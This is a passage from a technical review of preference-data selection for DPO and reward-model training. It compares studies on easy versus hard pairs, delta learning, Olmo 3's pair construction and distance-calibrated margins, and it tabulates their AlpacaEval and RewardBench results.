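Suppose the true gap is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88 per cent, and the error is +2 or −2 equally often. The probability is then 98 per cent half of the time and 50 per cent the other half, which averages 74 per cent and corresponds to a gap of only 1.05. The errors average zero but nearly halve the learned gap, because the logistic curve flattens at the top and an upward error raises the probability less than a downward one lowers it. Over many such pairs, the fitted weights shrink towards zero, which Deng and colleagues call *parameter shrinkage*. With a true gap of 6, the same errors reduce the fitted gap to 4.7, a loss of 22 per cent instead of 47. Errors are also less likely to reverse the label when the gap is wide. A developer who picks the pairs with the widest measured gaps will tend to pick those with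 positive errors, which inflates the weights and offsets some of the shrinkage.

This argument better explains why a model would learn preferences weakly than why it would learn the wrong ones. If all the weights shrink by the same factor, a reward model still ranks every pair in the same order. A DPO model would stay closer to its reference model, but a lower $\beta$ or longer training could make up for that. The proof also assumes that the errors are small compared with the gap, so it doesn't cover near-ties, which are the pairs the method is most likely to drop.

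The experiments are more persuasive. Deng and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs chosen in different ways. GPT-4 then compared the Llama model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback | Win rate, chosen by reward-model gap | Win rate, chosen by implicit gap |
|---|---|---|
| Widest positive gaps | 91.2% | 89.8% |
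| Gaps closest to zero | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative gaps | 25.8% | 37.0% |

Training on 2,000 random pairs gave 82.9 per cent, and training on the full dataset gave 81.0. Pairs with gaps near zero also did 3 to 8 points worse than random pairs on the other two datasets in the experiment, HH and TL;DR (a set of Reddit summaries). Strongly negative pairs did far more damage than pairs with gaps near zero.

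Wide gaps are not always safe either. On TL;DR, the pairs with the widest implicit gaps produced a win rate of 31 per cent, against 47 per cent for random pairs and 66 per cent for those with the widest reward-model gaps. Deng and colleagues therefore combine the two measures. They convert each gap to a probability that the label is right, $p_1$ or $p_2$, on a straight line between a lower and an upper limit, and compute

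$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to give 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5. A pair at or below one measure's lower limit gets a combined score of zero unless the other measure gives it a probability of 1. The combined score produced 83 per cent on TL;DR and ranked first or close to first on the other datasets.

The same rule worked with larger models and 6,000 pairs, a tenth of UltraFeedback. After SFT, Llama 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on the selected pairs, compared with 17.3 per cent on all the pairs and 12.3 per cent on a random tenth. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports a similar pattern in a comparison of three bands of rating gap, with 5,000 pairs from each. Plain DPO did best on the band with the widest gaps.

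Prompts, like pairs, can be too hard. In *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) had each model write five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model scored them, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. They counted a prompt as hard if the average score of ten responses was low. Tulu 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.2 per cent when trained on the hardest quarter of the prompts, and an average of 29.5 per cent when trained on three random samples of the same size from the easier prompts. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 26.0 and 28.6 per cent.

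Dropping the hardest 30 per cent of prompts raised Tulu's score from 34.4 to 36.9 per cent, while dropping a random 30 per cent lowered it to 33.5. The score began to fall again when more than the hardest 30 per cent were dropped. Improving the chosen responses to hard prompts did not help. For the hardest 40 per cent of prompts, picking the chosen response from 20 attempts instead of five lowered the score slightly, and taking it from a much larger model lowered the score to 26.1.

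### DPO with hard pairs

Qi and colleagues recommend the opposite selection. They measured implicit gaps with a version of Llama 3 8B that had already gone through preference training, kept the 10 per cent of pairs with the lowest signed gaps, and used them to train Tulu 3 8B. They did this with four datasets: UltraFeedback, SHP (385,000 pairs labelled by people), Skywork (77,000) and RLHFlow (100,000). On all four, training on the hard tenth worked better than training on a random tenth, and better than or practically as well as training on the full dataset.

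The advantage over random pairs was between 0.9 and 1.3 points, much smaller than the margins on the other side. Sampling error alone is about 1.4 points for a plain win rate of 20 per cent on 805 prompts. Four results in the same direction are still some evidence that the selection helps, or at least does no harm.

| Study and trained model | Pairs kept | Selected | Random, same size | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
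| Gao and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Easiest 50% of UltraFeedback by validation loss | 27.1 | not given | 15.1 |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | The same | 24.9 | not given | 18.2 |
| Deng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B after SFT | Easiest 10% of UltraFeedback by combined gap | 19.5 | 12.3 | 17.3 |
| Deng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct | The same | 30.0 | 22.7 | 28.6 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Tulu 3 8B | Easiest 70% of UltraFeedback prompts | 36.9 | 33.5 | 34.4 |
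| Xiao and colleagues, Mistral 7B Instruct | Easiest 50% of UltraFeedback prompts | 31.0 | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| Qi and colleagues, Tulu 3 8B | Hardest 10% of UltraFeedback by implicit gap | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| The same | Hardest 10% of SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| The same | Hardest 10% of Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| The same | Hardest 10% of RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

All scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. They are comparable within a row but not between studies, because the studies used different training settings.

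Two other results support choosing hard pairs. Deng and colleagues included a rule that keeps pairs whose two responses are about equally predictable from the prompt. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already gone through preference training, these pairs gave 28.2 per cent, well above random pairs and above the 26.3 per cent from pairs with the widest reward-model gaps. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues reason that an unclear or defective prompt produces responses of very uneven quality, so a wide gap may indicate a bad prompt. They filter prompts by the quality of the rejected response and the size of the gap, and report large gains.

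### Reward models

Reward models learn from the same labels, but the evidence for them comes from different tests and does not simply repeat the DPO results.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, start from the fact that most pairs have only one label. Let $p$ be the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response, and $m$ the model's current gap. The loss from a single label differs by $(1-p)m$ from the average loss over a very large number of labels, and the paper gives the mean square of this difference over the dataset as

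$$\big[\text{Var}(p) + (1 - \text{E}[p])^2\big] \times \text{E}[m^2]$$

The first factor is small when $p$ is high on average and varies little, so Lin and colleagues recommend pairs with large and consistent gaps.

The formula multiplies two averages as though $p$ and $m$ varied independently, but the paper defines $p$ as $\sigma(m)$. If $p$ is instead computed from $m$ for each pair, the difference is zero at a gap of zero, peaks at a gap of about 1.3, and then falls, so the calculation is not evidence against near-ties. The slope of the loss gives a better argument against them. A single label's pull on the gap is too strong by $1-p$, which is 0.5 for a tie and 0.12 for a pair with a true gap of 2. Over many near-ties, these excess pulls go in both directions and largely cancel, but they make training noisier.

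Lin and colleagues also checked how reliable the labels are. They took 512 pairs from HH, sorted them into fifths by reward-model gap, and asked GPT-4 to judge each pair 12 times. In the fifth with the widest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times for more than half of the pairs and agreed with 83 per cent of the labels. In the fifth with the narrowest gaps, it gave the same verdict every time for fewer than 40 per cent of the pairs and agreed with less than half of the labels. The percentages are rough because each fifth has only about 100 pairs, but the trend is clear. At least in HH, the labels on pairs with narrow gaps are often little better than random.

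They then trained an initial reward model on the data, removed the pairs with the smallest gaps between the two responses' scores, and trained again. With three base models of three to seven billion parameters, the filtered data gave higher "calibrated accuracy" and better language models after RLHF. The improvement in the language models matters more, because calibrated accuracy is the accuracy implied by the reward model's own score gaps and can rise when those gaps widen, even if the model ranks no more pairs correctly. The filter also ignores the sign of the gap, so it keeps pairs that the initial model confidently ranks against their labels. These were the most harmful kind of pair in the DPO experiments of Deng and colleagues.

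Qi and colleagues tested their hard pairs on reward models too, using Google's two-billion-parameter gemma-2-2b-it and RewardBench.

| Dataset | Total: hardest 10% | Total: random 10% | Total: all | Reasoning: hardest 10% | Reasoning: random 10% | Reasoning: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 83.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 69.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 |
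| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 75.6 | 77.2 |

Training on hard pairs gave total scores 1 to 4 points higher than training on random pairs, but training on the full dataset beat both on three of the four datasets. Small differences in these totals mean little, because the paper describes them as averages of the four categories but they do not match the plain averages. Plain averages would put the hard tenth ahead of the full dataset on SHP, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow.

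Training on a tenth of Skywork lowered the Reasoning score by about 20 points, whether the tenth was hard or random. On three of the four datasets, the hard tenth did worse on Reasoning than the random one. The improvement in the total score came mostly from Chat-Hard, where the differences between conversational answers are subtle. The hard tenth of Skywork scored 77.9 there, against 68.9 for the full dataset. A developer who looked only at the total would miss that Chat-Hard had improved while Reasoning had declined.

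On SHP, the hardest 5 per cent of pairs gave a total of 62.8, compared with 70.6 for the hardest 10 per cent. The pairs with the lowest signed gaps probably include many wrong labels, which the next 5 per cent then dilutes. A shortage of data can hardly explain the difference, since 5 per cent of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the tenth of UltraFeedback that gave 73.3. Length explains part of the gain from choosing hard pairs, but not most of it. On Skywork, the longest tenth of the pairs gave 73.0, between the results for the random tenth and the hardest tenth.

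### Why the studies disagree

Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to settle the dispute in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, probably in a workshop. They assumed an oracle, a reward model whose scores are correct by definition, so that the true gap of every pair was known. They compared easy and hard pairs for reward models, DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. Easier pairs gave better results with all three methods, especially for small models. The easiest 20 per cent often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute. Easy pairs still gave better results when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates.

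**Label noise.** Wrong labels are more common among pairs with narrow gaps, so easy pairs might work better only because their labels are more often right. The oracle study shows that this isn't the whole explanation, provided that the oracle's scores decide each label directly. If the labels are instead drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, those for narrow-gap pairs would still be unreliable. Correcting labels in real data also helped only a little. When Gao and colleagues used a strong reward model to find and reverse suspicious labels in UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate rose by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. Noise still matters in practice. It is the obvious explanation for the damage from strongly negative gaps, and easy pairs had a larger advantage on UltraFeedback than on the cleaner dataset.

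An oracle's gap, like an annotator's rating, measures quality rather than how difficult a pair is for the model to learn, so its hard pairs are those whose responses are nearly equal in quality. The earlier example of a product with one wrong digit would be easy by the oracle study's measure but hard by Qi and colleagues' measure, and both studies could be right to keep it.

Huang, Wu and colleagues observe in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* that external and implicit gaps often lead to contradictory assessments of the same pair. They propose to measure the pair's "alignment potential", which is how far the model's current implicit gap falls short of the gap indicated by the external scores. A pair scores high if one response is clearly better and the model has not yet learned to prefer it. Near-ties and pairs that the model has already mastered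 score low because there is little to learn from them.

The same confusion of terms explains an apparent conflict over GRPO. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found that GRPO on maths problems worked best with the hardest examples, which in some cases beat easy ones by more than 30 percentage points. The paper counts a problem as hard if the model usually fails it but sometimes solves it. A right and a wrong answer to such a problem are easy to tell apart, so the gap in reward is wide, and Wibisono and colleagues would call the two an easy pair.

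Selecting pairs by the same measure of difficulty can still give different results. Deng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both selected the UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest signed implicit gaps and trained with DPO. Deng and colleagues' selection ruined the model, while Qi and colleagues' slightly improved on random pairs. The most likely reason is that they measured the gaps with different models. Deng and colleagues used one that had just been trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, so a strongly negative gap meant that a pair contradicted the rest of the dataset. Qi and colleagues used one with different preference training, so a negative gap may only mean that UltraFeedback rewards something different from what that training rewarded. Deng and colleagues' selection was also more extreme, at about 3 per cent of the dataset instead of 10. Neither group tested these explanations.

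Preference variance may be a better selection criterion than the reward gap. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selects prompts for which the probability of preferring one response to another varies widely across pairs of responses the model might write. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this method beat selection by the widest reward gap on two datasets and with all three reward models tested. Training on the human-labelled pairs for the 10% of prompts with the highest variance also produced a better model than the best checkpoint from training on the full dataset.

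**Model size.** In four studies, stronger models could make use of harder data. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the 7,000-pair dataset, ten times each. According to a curve fitted to their results, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64 per cent for the model with three billion parameters to 81 per cent for the one with 14 billion. Deng and colleagues found that the selected tenth of UltraFeedback beat the full dataset by 8.0 points for Mistral 7B and 6.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.2 for Qwen 2.5 14B. Wibisono and colleagues found the same trend with the oracle, so wrong labels alone do not explain it.

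The effect of prompt difficulty depends on a model's earlier training as well as its size. Xiao and colleagues found almost no difference between hard and easy prompts for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with scores of 34.3 and 34.8 per cent. That model is the same size as Tulu 3 8B but had better training beforehand. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, from the main programme of ICLR 2026, estimates how much training on each pair would improve or worsen a given model on validation data. It concludes that a pair's value depends on the model, so one that helps one model can harm another. The exact calculation takes a lot of compute, so the paper approximates it by combining two scores that need less. Both are computed with the model in question, and their errors partly offset each other.

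Model size cannot explain Qi and colleagues' results, however. They trained models with two and eight billion parameters, sizes at which hard pairs should do harm if the other studies are right.

When a selected tenth of a dataset beats the full dataset, the reason may be its smaller size rather than the selection. In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, a random tenth of Skywork also beat the full dataset, by 19.6 to 18.1 per cent. For the same number of passes over the data, training on the full dataset takes ten times as many steps, which gives the model more opportunity to overfit. It is fairer to compare selected pairs with a random subset of the same size. In that comparison, easy pairs gained about 7 points over random ones with UltraFeedback in the study by Deng and colleagues, and hard pairs gained about 1 point in the study by Qi and colleagues. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026)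 reports that random selection can be a strong baseline for DPO on newly generated pairs.

The share of data kept also has to suit the selection method. Qi and colleagues report that their hard pairs beat a method they attribute to Gao and colleagues, but they kept only 10 per cent of the data when they ran that method. Gao and colleagues had found that keeping half or more works best, and that a model trained on only the very easiest pairs does worse. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as selecting by margin and reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues select by validation loss. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether easy or hard pairs are better.

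The right mix of easy and hard pairs also depends on $\beta$. Suppose the log of the probability ratio between two responses has grown by 40. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit gap is 4, and the pair has only 4 per cent of the weight of a pair that the model has not begun to learn. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the gap is 0.4, and the pair keeps 80 per cent of that weight. Easy pairs therefore keep affecting training for much longer when $\beta$ is small. Deng and colleagues found that 3,000 selected pairs could match a full dataset 20 times as large with $\beta$ at 0.01, the value that Gao and colleagues used throughout.

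The studies use different tests. Almost all the DPO results come from AlpacaEval 2, which rewards helpful-sounding answers to everyday requests. Easy pairs could be enough for that but not for programming or mathematics. The collapse of the Reasoning score on Skywork shows that a total score can obscure a large drop in one subject, and the DPO studies offer no comparable breakdown by subject. The oracle study doesn't settle the question either, because its single quality score doesn't separate the subjects.

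Overall, the evidence favours dropping near-ties and pairs with strongly negative gaps, especially for small models, but it does not favour dropping pairs with a clear and correct answer just because they are hard for the model.

### What to keep for a small model

For DPO on a model of up to about eight billion parameters that has just finished SFT, a sensible starting point is to train on the easiest 50 to 65 per cent of the pairs, or closer to 50 if the labels are unreliable. The developer can rank the pairs by validation loss if there is compute to spare, and otherwise by a combination of the reward-model and implicit reward gaps. The developer should drop any pair with a strongly negative gap on both measures unless someone has read it and confirmed the label. Keeping only a tenth of the pairs makes sense mainly when compute is limited, and the combined measure is then safer than either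 gap alone.

The developer should make the cut within each subject, because a single cut-off for the whole dataset could remove mostly maths and programming pairs, as it would in the invented audit. Testing whether the cut helped takes three training runs: one on the selected pairs, one on a random subset of the same size, and one on the full dataset. Scoring each subject separately will show whether the model improved at conversation but got worse at maths.

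It is better to remove fewer pairs when the reward model is small. Near-ties add noise and can be removed, but on Skywork any reduction to a tenth lowered the Reasoning score far more than it raised scores elsewhere. Maths and code pairs with checked labels are worth keeping even if the model misranks them.

### What to keep for a large model

For a model of 14 billion parameters or more, or a smaller one that has already had good preference training, the developer should start with the full dataset and remove only wrong labels and confirmed near-ties. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with 81 per cent of the data. Larger models can probably use more, though neither Gao and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues tested a larger model. The developer should measure difficulty with the large model itself, because filtering by a small model's ranking would remove pairs that only the small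 model finds hard.

Selecting pairs can still save compute at this size. Qwen 2.5 14B did as well when trained on a selected tenth of UltraFeedback as on the whole dataset, at least on AlpacaEval 2. If quality matters more than compute, checking the labels of the pairs that the model gets wrong is a better use of time. The correctly labeled ones contain what the model has yet to learn, and a large model is the most likely to learn it.

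## Setting the quality gap when generating pairs

Filtering can only keep or drop pairs that are already in a dataset, so it is limited to the quality gaps those pairs have. But language models wrote the responses in most open preference datasets, so a developer who generates new pairs can set the gap by choosing which models write the responses and which responses to pair.

### Delta learning

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes the simplest way to set the quality gap. A larger model writes the chosen response to each prompt, and a smaller model from the same family writes the rejected one. No judge compares the two. The method treats the larger model's response as better because that model is better on average, and accepts that some labels will be wrong. The paper claims this can work even when both models are weaker than the one being trained.

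Imitating a weaker model's responses makes a stronger model worse, as expected. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, then trained two Llama models on the rest and averaged each model's scores over eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT on the chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
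| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

A toy experiment shows where the difference comes from. The 3B model initially averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4, because SFT pulls a model towards its examples. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it averaged 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. These pairs taught the model to write more headings without indicating where to stop. Reversing the labels cut the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both answers left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

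Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier that sorts points into two classes. A unit vector $\theta^*$ represents the correct classifier, and any other classifier's accuracy is $1 - \text{angle}/\pi$, where the angle is the one it makes with $\theta^*$. A student learns to prefer the labels of a stronger teacher $\theta_c$ to those of a weaker teacher $\theta_r$. With a simplified preference loss, and with both teachers scaled to unit length, the average update points along

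$$\theta_c - \theta_r$$

The part of this vector that points towards $\theta^*$ has length $\cos(\theta_c, \theta^*) - \cos(\theta_r, \theta^*)$, which is positive whenever $\theta_c$ is the better teacher, however bad both are. Teachers with accuracies of 70 and 60 per cent have cosines of 0.59 and 0.31, so this length is 0.28. The rest of the vector comes from the teachers' mistakes. In a space with many dimensions, these are nearly at right angles to the student's mistakes, so at first they do little harm. The proof shows that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of teacher pairs with these accuracies can improve a student with 80 per cent accuracy.

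However, the gain in this model is tiny. If the mistakes are exactly at right angles, stopping at the best point takes the student from 80 to 80.2 per cent. About twice as much training brings it back to 80, and unlimited training would lower it to 57. The proof explains why the direction is right and why stopping early helps, but the larger gains in language models need another explanation.

Those gains came from a test on Tulu 3, an open training recipe. Its preference data starts from 271,000 prompts, with responses from large models and GPT-4o scores that cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced every pair with a response from Qwen 2.5 3B (chosen) and one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B (rejected). The SFT model averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks. DPO raised that to 63.0 with the original pairs and 63.4 with the new ones, although Qwen 2.5 3B itself averages only 57.5. When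 GPT-4o relabelled the new pairs, it preferred the 3B model's response 80.5 per cent of the time, and training on its labels gave 62.9.

Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to find out how wide the quality gap should be. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale scored by GPT-4o, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B one left the trained model worse than before training. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing rejected responses that were far better than anything the model could write.

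Delta learning also seems to work for step-by-step reasoning. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths pairs from two small models, without checking any answers. The model did about as well as when they trained it on pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, where the chosen answer was correct and the rejected one was wrong.

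Another of their results is harder to explain. When both responses came from one model, every combination of right and wrong answers raised the maths average, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, including pairs in which the wrong answer was the chosen one. The reasoning in those responses may have been better even though the answer was wrong, or some of the gain may have nothing to do with the labels. Geng and colleagues' own control is evidence against the second explanation. Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.4 points when trained to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model, and lost 0.7 when they reversed the labels.

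### Restoring the gap in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI adopted delta learning for Olmo 3, a family of models whose training data is public. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of pairs on a development version of the seven-billion-parameter model. The average covers nine benchmarks, five of which appear here, including BigBench-Hard (reasoning puzzles), MATH (competition problems) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

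| Training data | Average | BigBench-Hard | MATH | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 17.9 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| Pairs from the older OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 12.7 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Better generators and judge | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 14.7 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 18.2 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
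| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 19.1 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Delta pairs alone | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 22.0 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Delta pairs and judged pairs | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 21.1 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

Ettinger and colleagues first updated the OLMo 2 method by using newer models to write the responses and GPT-4.1 to judge them, but the average score did not improve. They think nearly all the new generators were too good, so the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed in quality. They restored the gap by including responses from weak models in every set and always using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. Together these changes added 2.0 points to the average. Delta pairs, in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, did slightly better without any judge.

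Using both kinds of pairs averaged 60.4, which is 2.8 points more than delta pairs alone. This is weaker evidence for combining them than it looks, because about 69 per cent of the gain comes from BigBench-Hard, which rose by 17.4 points to a level that neither source came near alone. The average across the other eight benchmarks rose by only 1.0 point, and three of them fell slightly. The BigBench-Hard gain may be real, or it may depend on something narrow, such as how the model formats its answers. IFEval gives a more modest reason to combine the two, since delta pairs alone lowered it by 4.6 points from the SFT score and adding the judged pairs recovered nearly all of that.

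### The gap or the chosen response?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, though they started with the same model as Geng and colleagues, the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B. They collected five responses to each prompt and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst.

In experiments on UltraFeedback prompts, improving the chosen response from low to best while keeping the worst response as the rejected one raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8 to 36.5 per cent. Lowering the rejected response from high to worst while keeping the best response as the chosen one raised the win rate only from 33.6 to 36.5 per cent.

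Improving the chosen response also widens the gap, so they ran a second experiment to separate the two.

| What changed | Average score of chosen responses | Average reward gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, similar gap | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3 → 33.0 |
| Better chosen responses, similar gap | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3 → 28.4 |
| Wider gap, same chosen responses | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6 → 33.0 |
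| Wider gap, same chosen responses | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4 → 29.2 |

Better chosen responses were worth 7 to 9 points, and a wider gap was worth about 1.

Pan and colleagues support this with a formula for the model that DPO would reach if it minimised the loss completely. If $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the distributions from which the chosen and rejected responses come, drawn independently, that model is

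$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

When $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the two lower terms cancel and the trained model reproduces $\pi_c$. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become.

But the same formula predicts delta learning. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the reference model is right 80 per cent of the time, the chosen responses 60 per cent and the rejected ones 40 per cent. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model's odds of a right answer are $4 \times (0.6/0.4) \div (0.4/0.6) = 9$, so it is right 90 per cent of the time. SFT on the chosen responses would train the model towards 60 per cent. The accuracy of the chosen responses is a ceiling only when the rejected ones come from the reference model.

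The experimental results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Geng and colleagues found that widening the gap stops helping beyond a certain point, and the gap Pan and colleagues started with may already have been past that point, though their scores are on a different scale. The measured gain also depends on the benchmark. In the first row of the table above, improving the chosen responses added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 3.0 on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), 3.1 on IFEval and 0.7 on GSM8K (school maths problems). Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, most of which do not reward a pleasing style.

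The Olmo 3 results fit this reading well. Better generators raised AlpacaEval 2 by 12.3 points but did not change the average. Worse rejected responses then raised the average by 2.0 points, with gains in programming and reasoning, but slightly lowered AlpacaEval 2. So the quality of the chosen response probably matters most for conversation, while the quality gap matters more for other skills, at least until it is wide enough.

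Mediocre chosen responses can be enough, even on the test that favours Pan and colleagues' view. Training on pairs with chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B raised Tulu 3 8B's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.2 to 36.1 per cent, although Qwen 2.5 3B itself scores only 17.8. Tulu 3's original pairs, which have better chosen responses, gave 32.8. The chosen responses do have to be roughly as good as what the model already writes. When they came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is far weaker than Tulu 3 8B, the model improved less than the size of the quality gap would suggest.

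### Gaps that are too wide

A developer can also sample several responses from the model in training and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Sampling more responses widens the gap. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average gap is 2.3 standard deviations for five responses and about 5.9 for 400.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, using Llama 3 8B Instruct and prompts from UltraFeedback. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2 per cent with five responses per prompt to 46.9 with 20, then fell to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400. They then kept the best of the 400 responses as the chosen one and varied the rejected one.

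| Rejected response, by reward score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Worst of the 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below the mean | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 28.4% |

Sampling error is nearly 2 points here, so the three middle results are effectively equal, but the drops at both ends are too large to be chance. The model scored 23.8 before training, so pairing the best response with another very good one achieved little. (Another table in the paper gives the starting score as 16.6, which looks like a copying mistake because the same figure appears as a different model's result.) Experiments on four models with 200 responses per prompt showed much the same pattern.

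The researchers attribute the drop at the widest gaps to saturation, meaning that a pair with a very large gap has almost no weight in training. In DPO, however, the weight depends on the implicit reward gap, not the reward model's, so it shrinks only once the model has learned the pair. That presumably happens quickly when the rejected response is very bad, and training loss did fall lowest on best-against-worst pairs. It may also matter that the worst of 400 responses is an outlier the model rarely writes, so learning to avoid it does little for ordinary answers. Using a response two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected one gave a score 7 points higher, even though that response would be only about the ninth worst of the 400.

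The worst of five random responses works about as well for the rejected response as one selected from 400, so any further samples can go towards finding a better chosen response. Three of the four models kept improving as the number of samples rose from five to 200, while Llama 3 8B Instruct slipped a little after 100. The gains are modest. Going from five responses to 400 raised Llama's score by about 4 points for 80 times as much sampling. Olmo 3's rule of rejecting the worst response is consistent with this as long as the judge sees only a small set of responses for each prompt.

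### Dividing the gap by the distance

Two pairs with the same reward gap can differ in how much else separates their responses. One rejected response may contain a single wrong step, while another also has a different tone, layout and length. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, measure this with the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta_{\text{ext}}) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

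The numerator is zero when the reward model gives both responses the same score, and it grows with the gap between the scores. In the denominator, $e$ is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Suppose two pairs both have a reward gap of 0.04, a typical value for the reward model in this study, so the numerator is 0.01. If $e$ is 100 and $p$ is 19, the DCRM is 0.01/120. If $e$ is 500 and $p$ is 99, the DCRM is 0.01/600, a fifth as large.

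Across the datasets that Huang and Goyal built, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances. They then chose the pair with the highest DCRM from an existing pool of responses to each prompt. For Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.8 to 24.8 per cent with the model's own responses, and from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent with responses from Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The second comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the original dataset had only one response from each model to choose from.

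The reward gap contributes most to DCRM's results. When pairs were selected from Llama 2 7B's own responses, the full formula gave 22.4 per cent, the formula without the edit distance gave 24.0, and the formula without the reward gap gave 14.8. DCRM is also in some tension with Xie and colleagues' earlier finding that reward models learn too little from pairs with similar internal representations. Two programs that differ only by a one-letter bug would have a high DCRM but might still produce a very weak update. DCRM is probably most useful for choosing among conversational responses, the only kind on which Huang and Goyal trained.

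### When style gives the label away

Huang and Goyal also tested a version of delta learning with two unrelated models. They reused the Gemma and Mistral responses and always labelled Gemma's as chosen. Llama 3.2 1B's score fell from 14.2 per cent before training to 10.3 with these labels, whereas training on a reward model's labels had raised it to 20.0. The reward model scored Gemma's response higher only about 70 per cent of the time, so many of the fixed labels were probably wrong. Gemma also used more emojis, and the trained model learned stylistic features like this.

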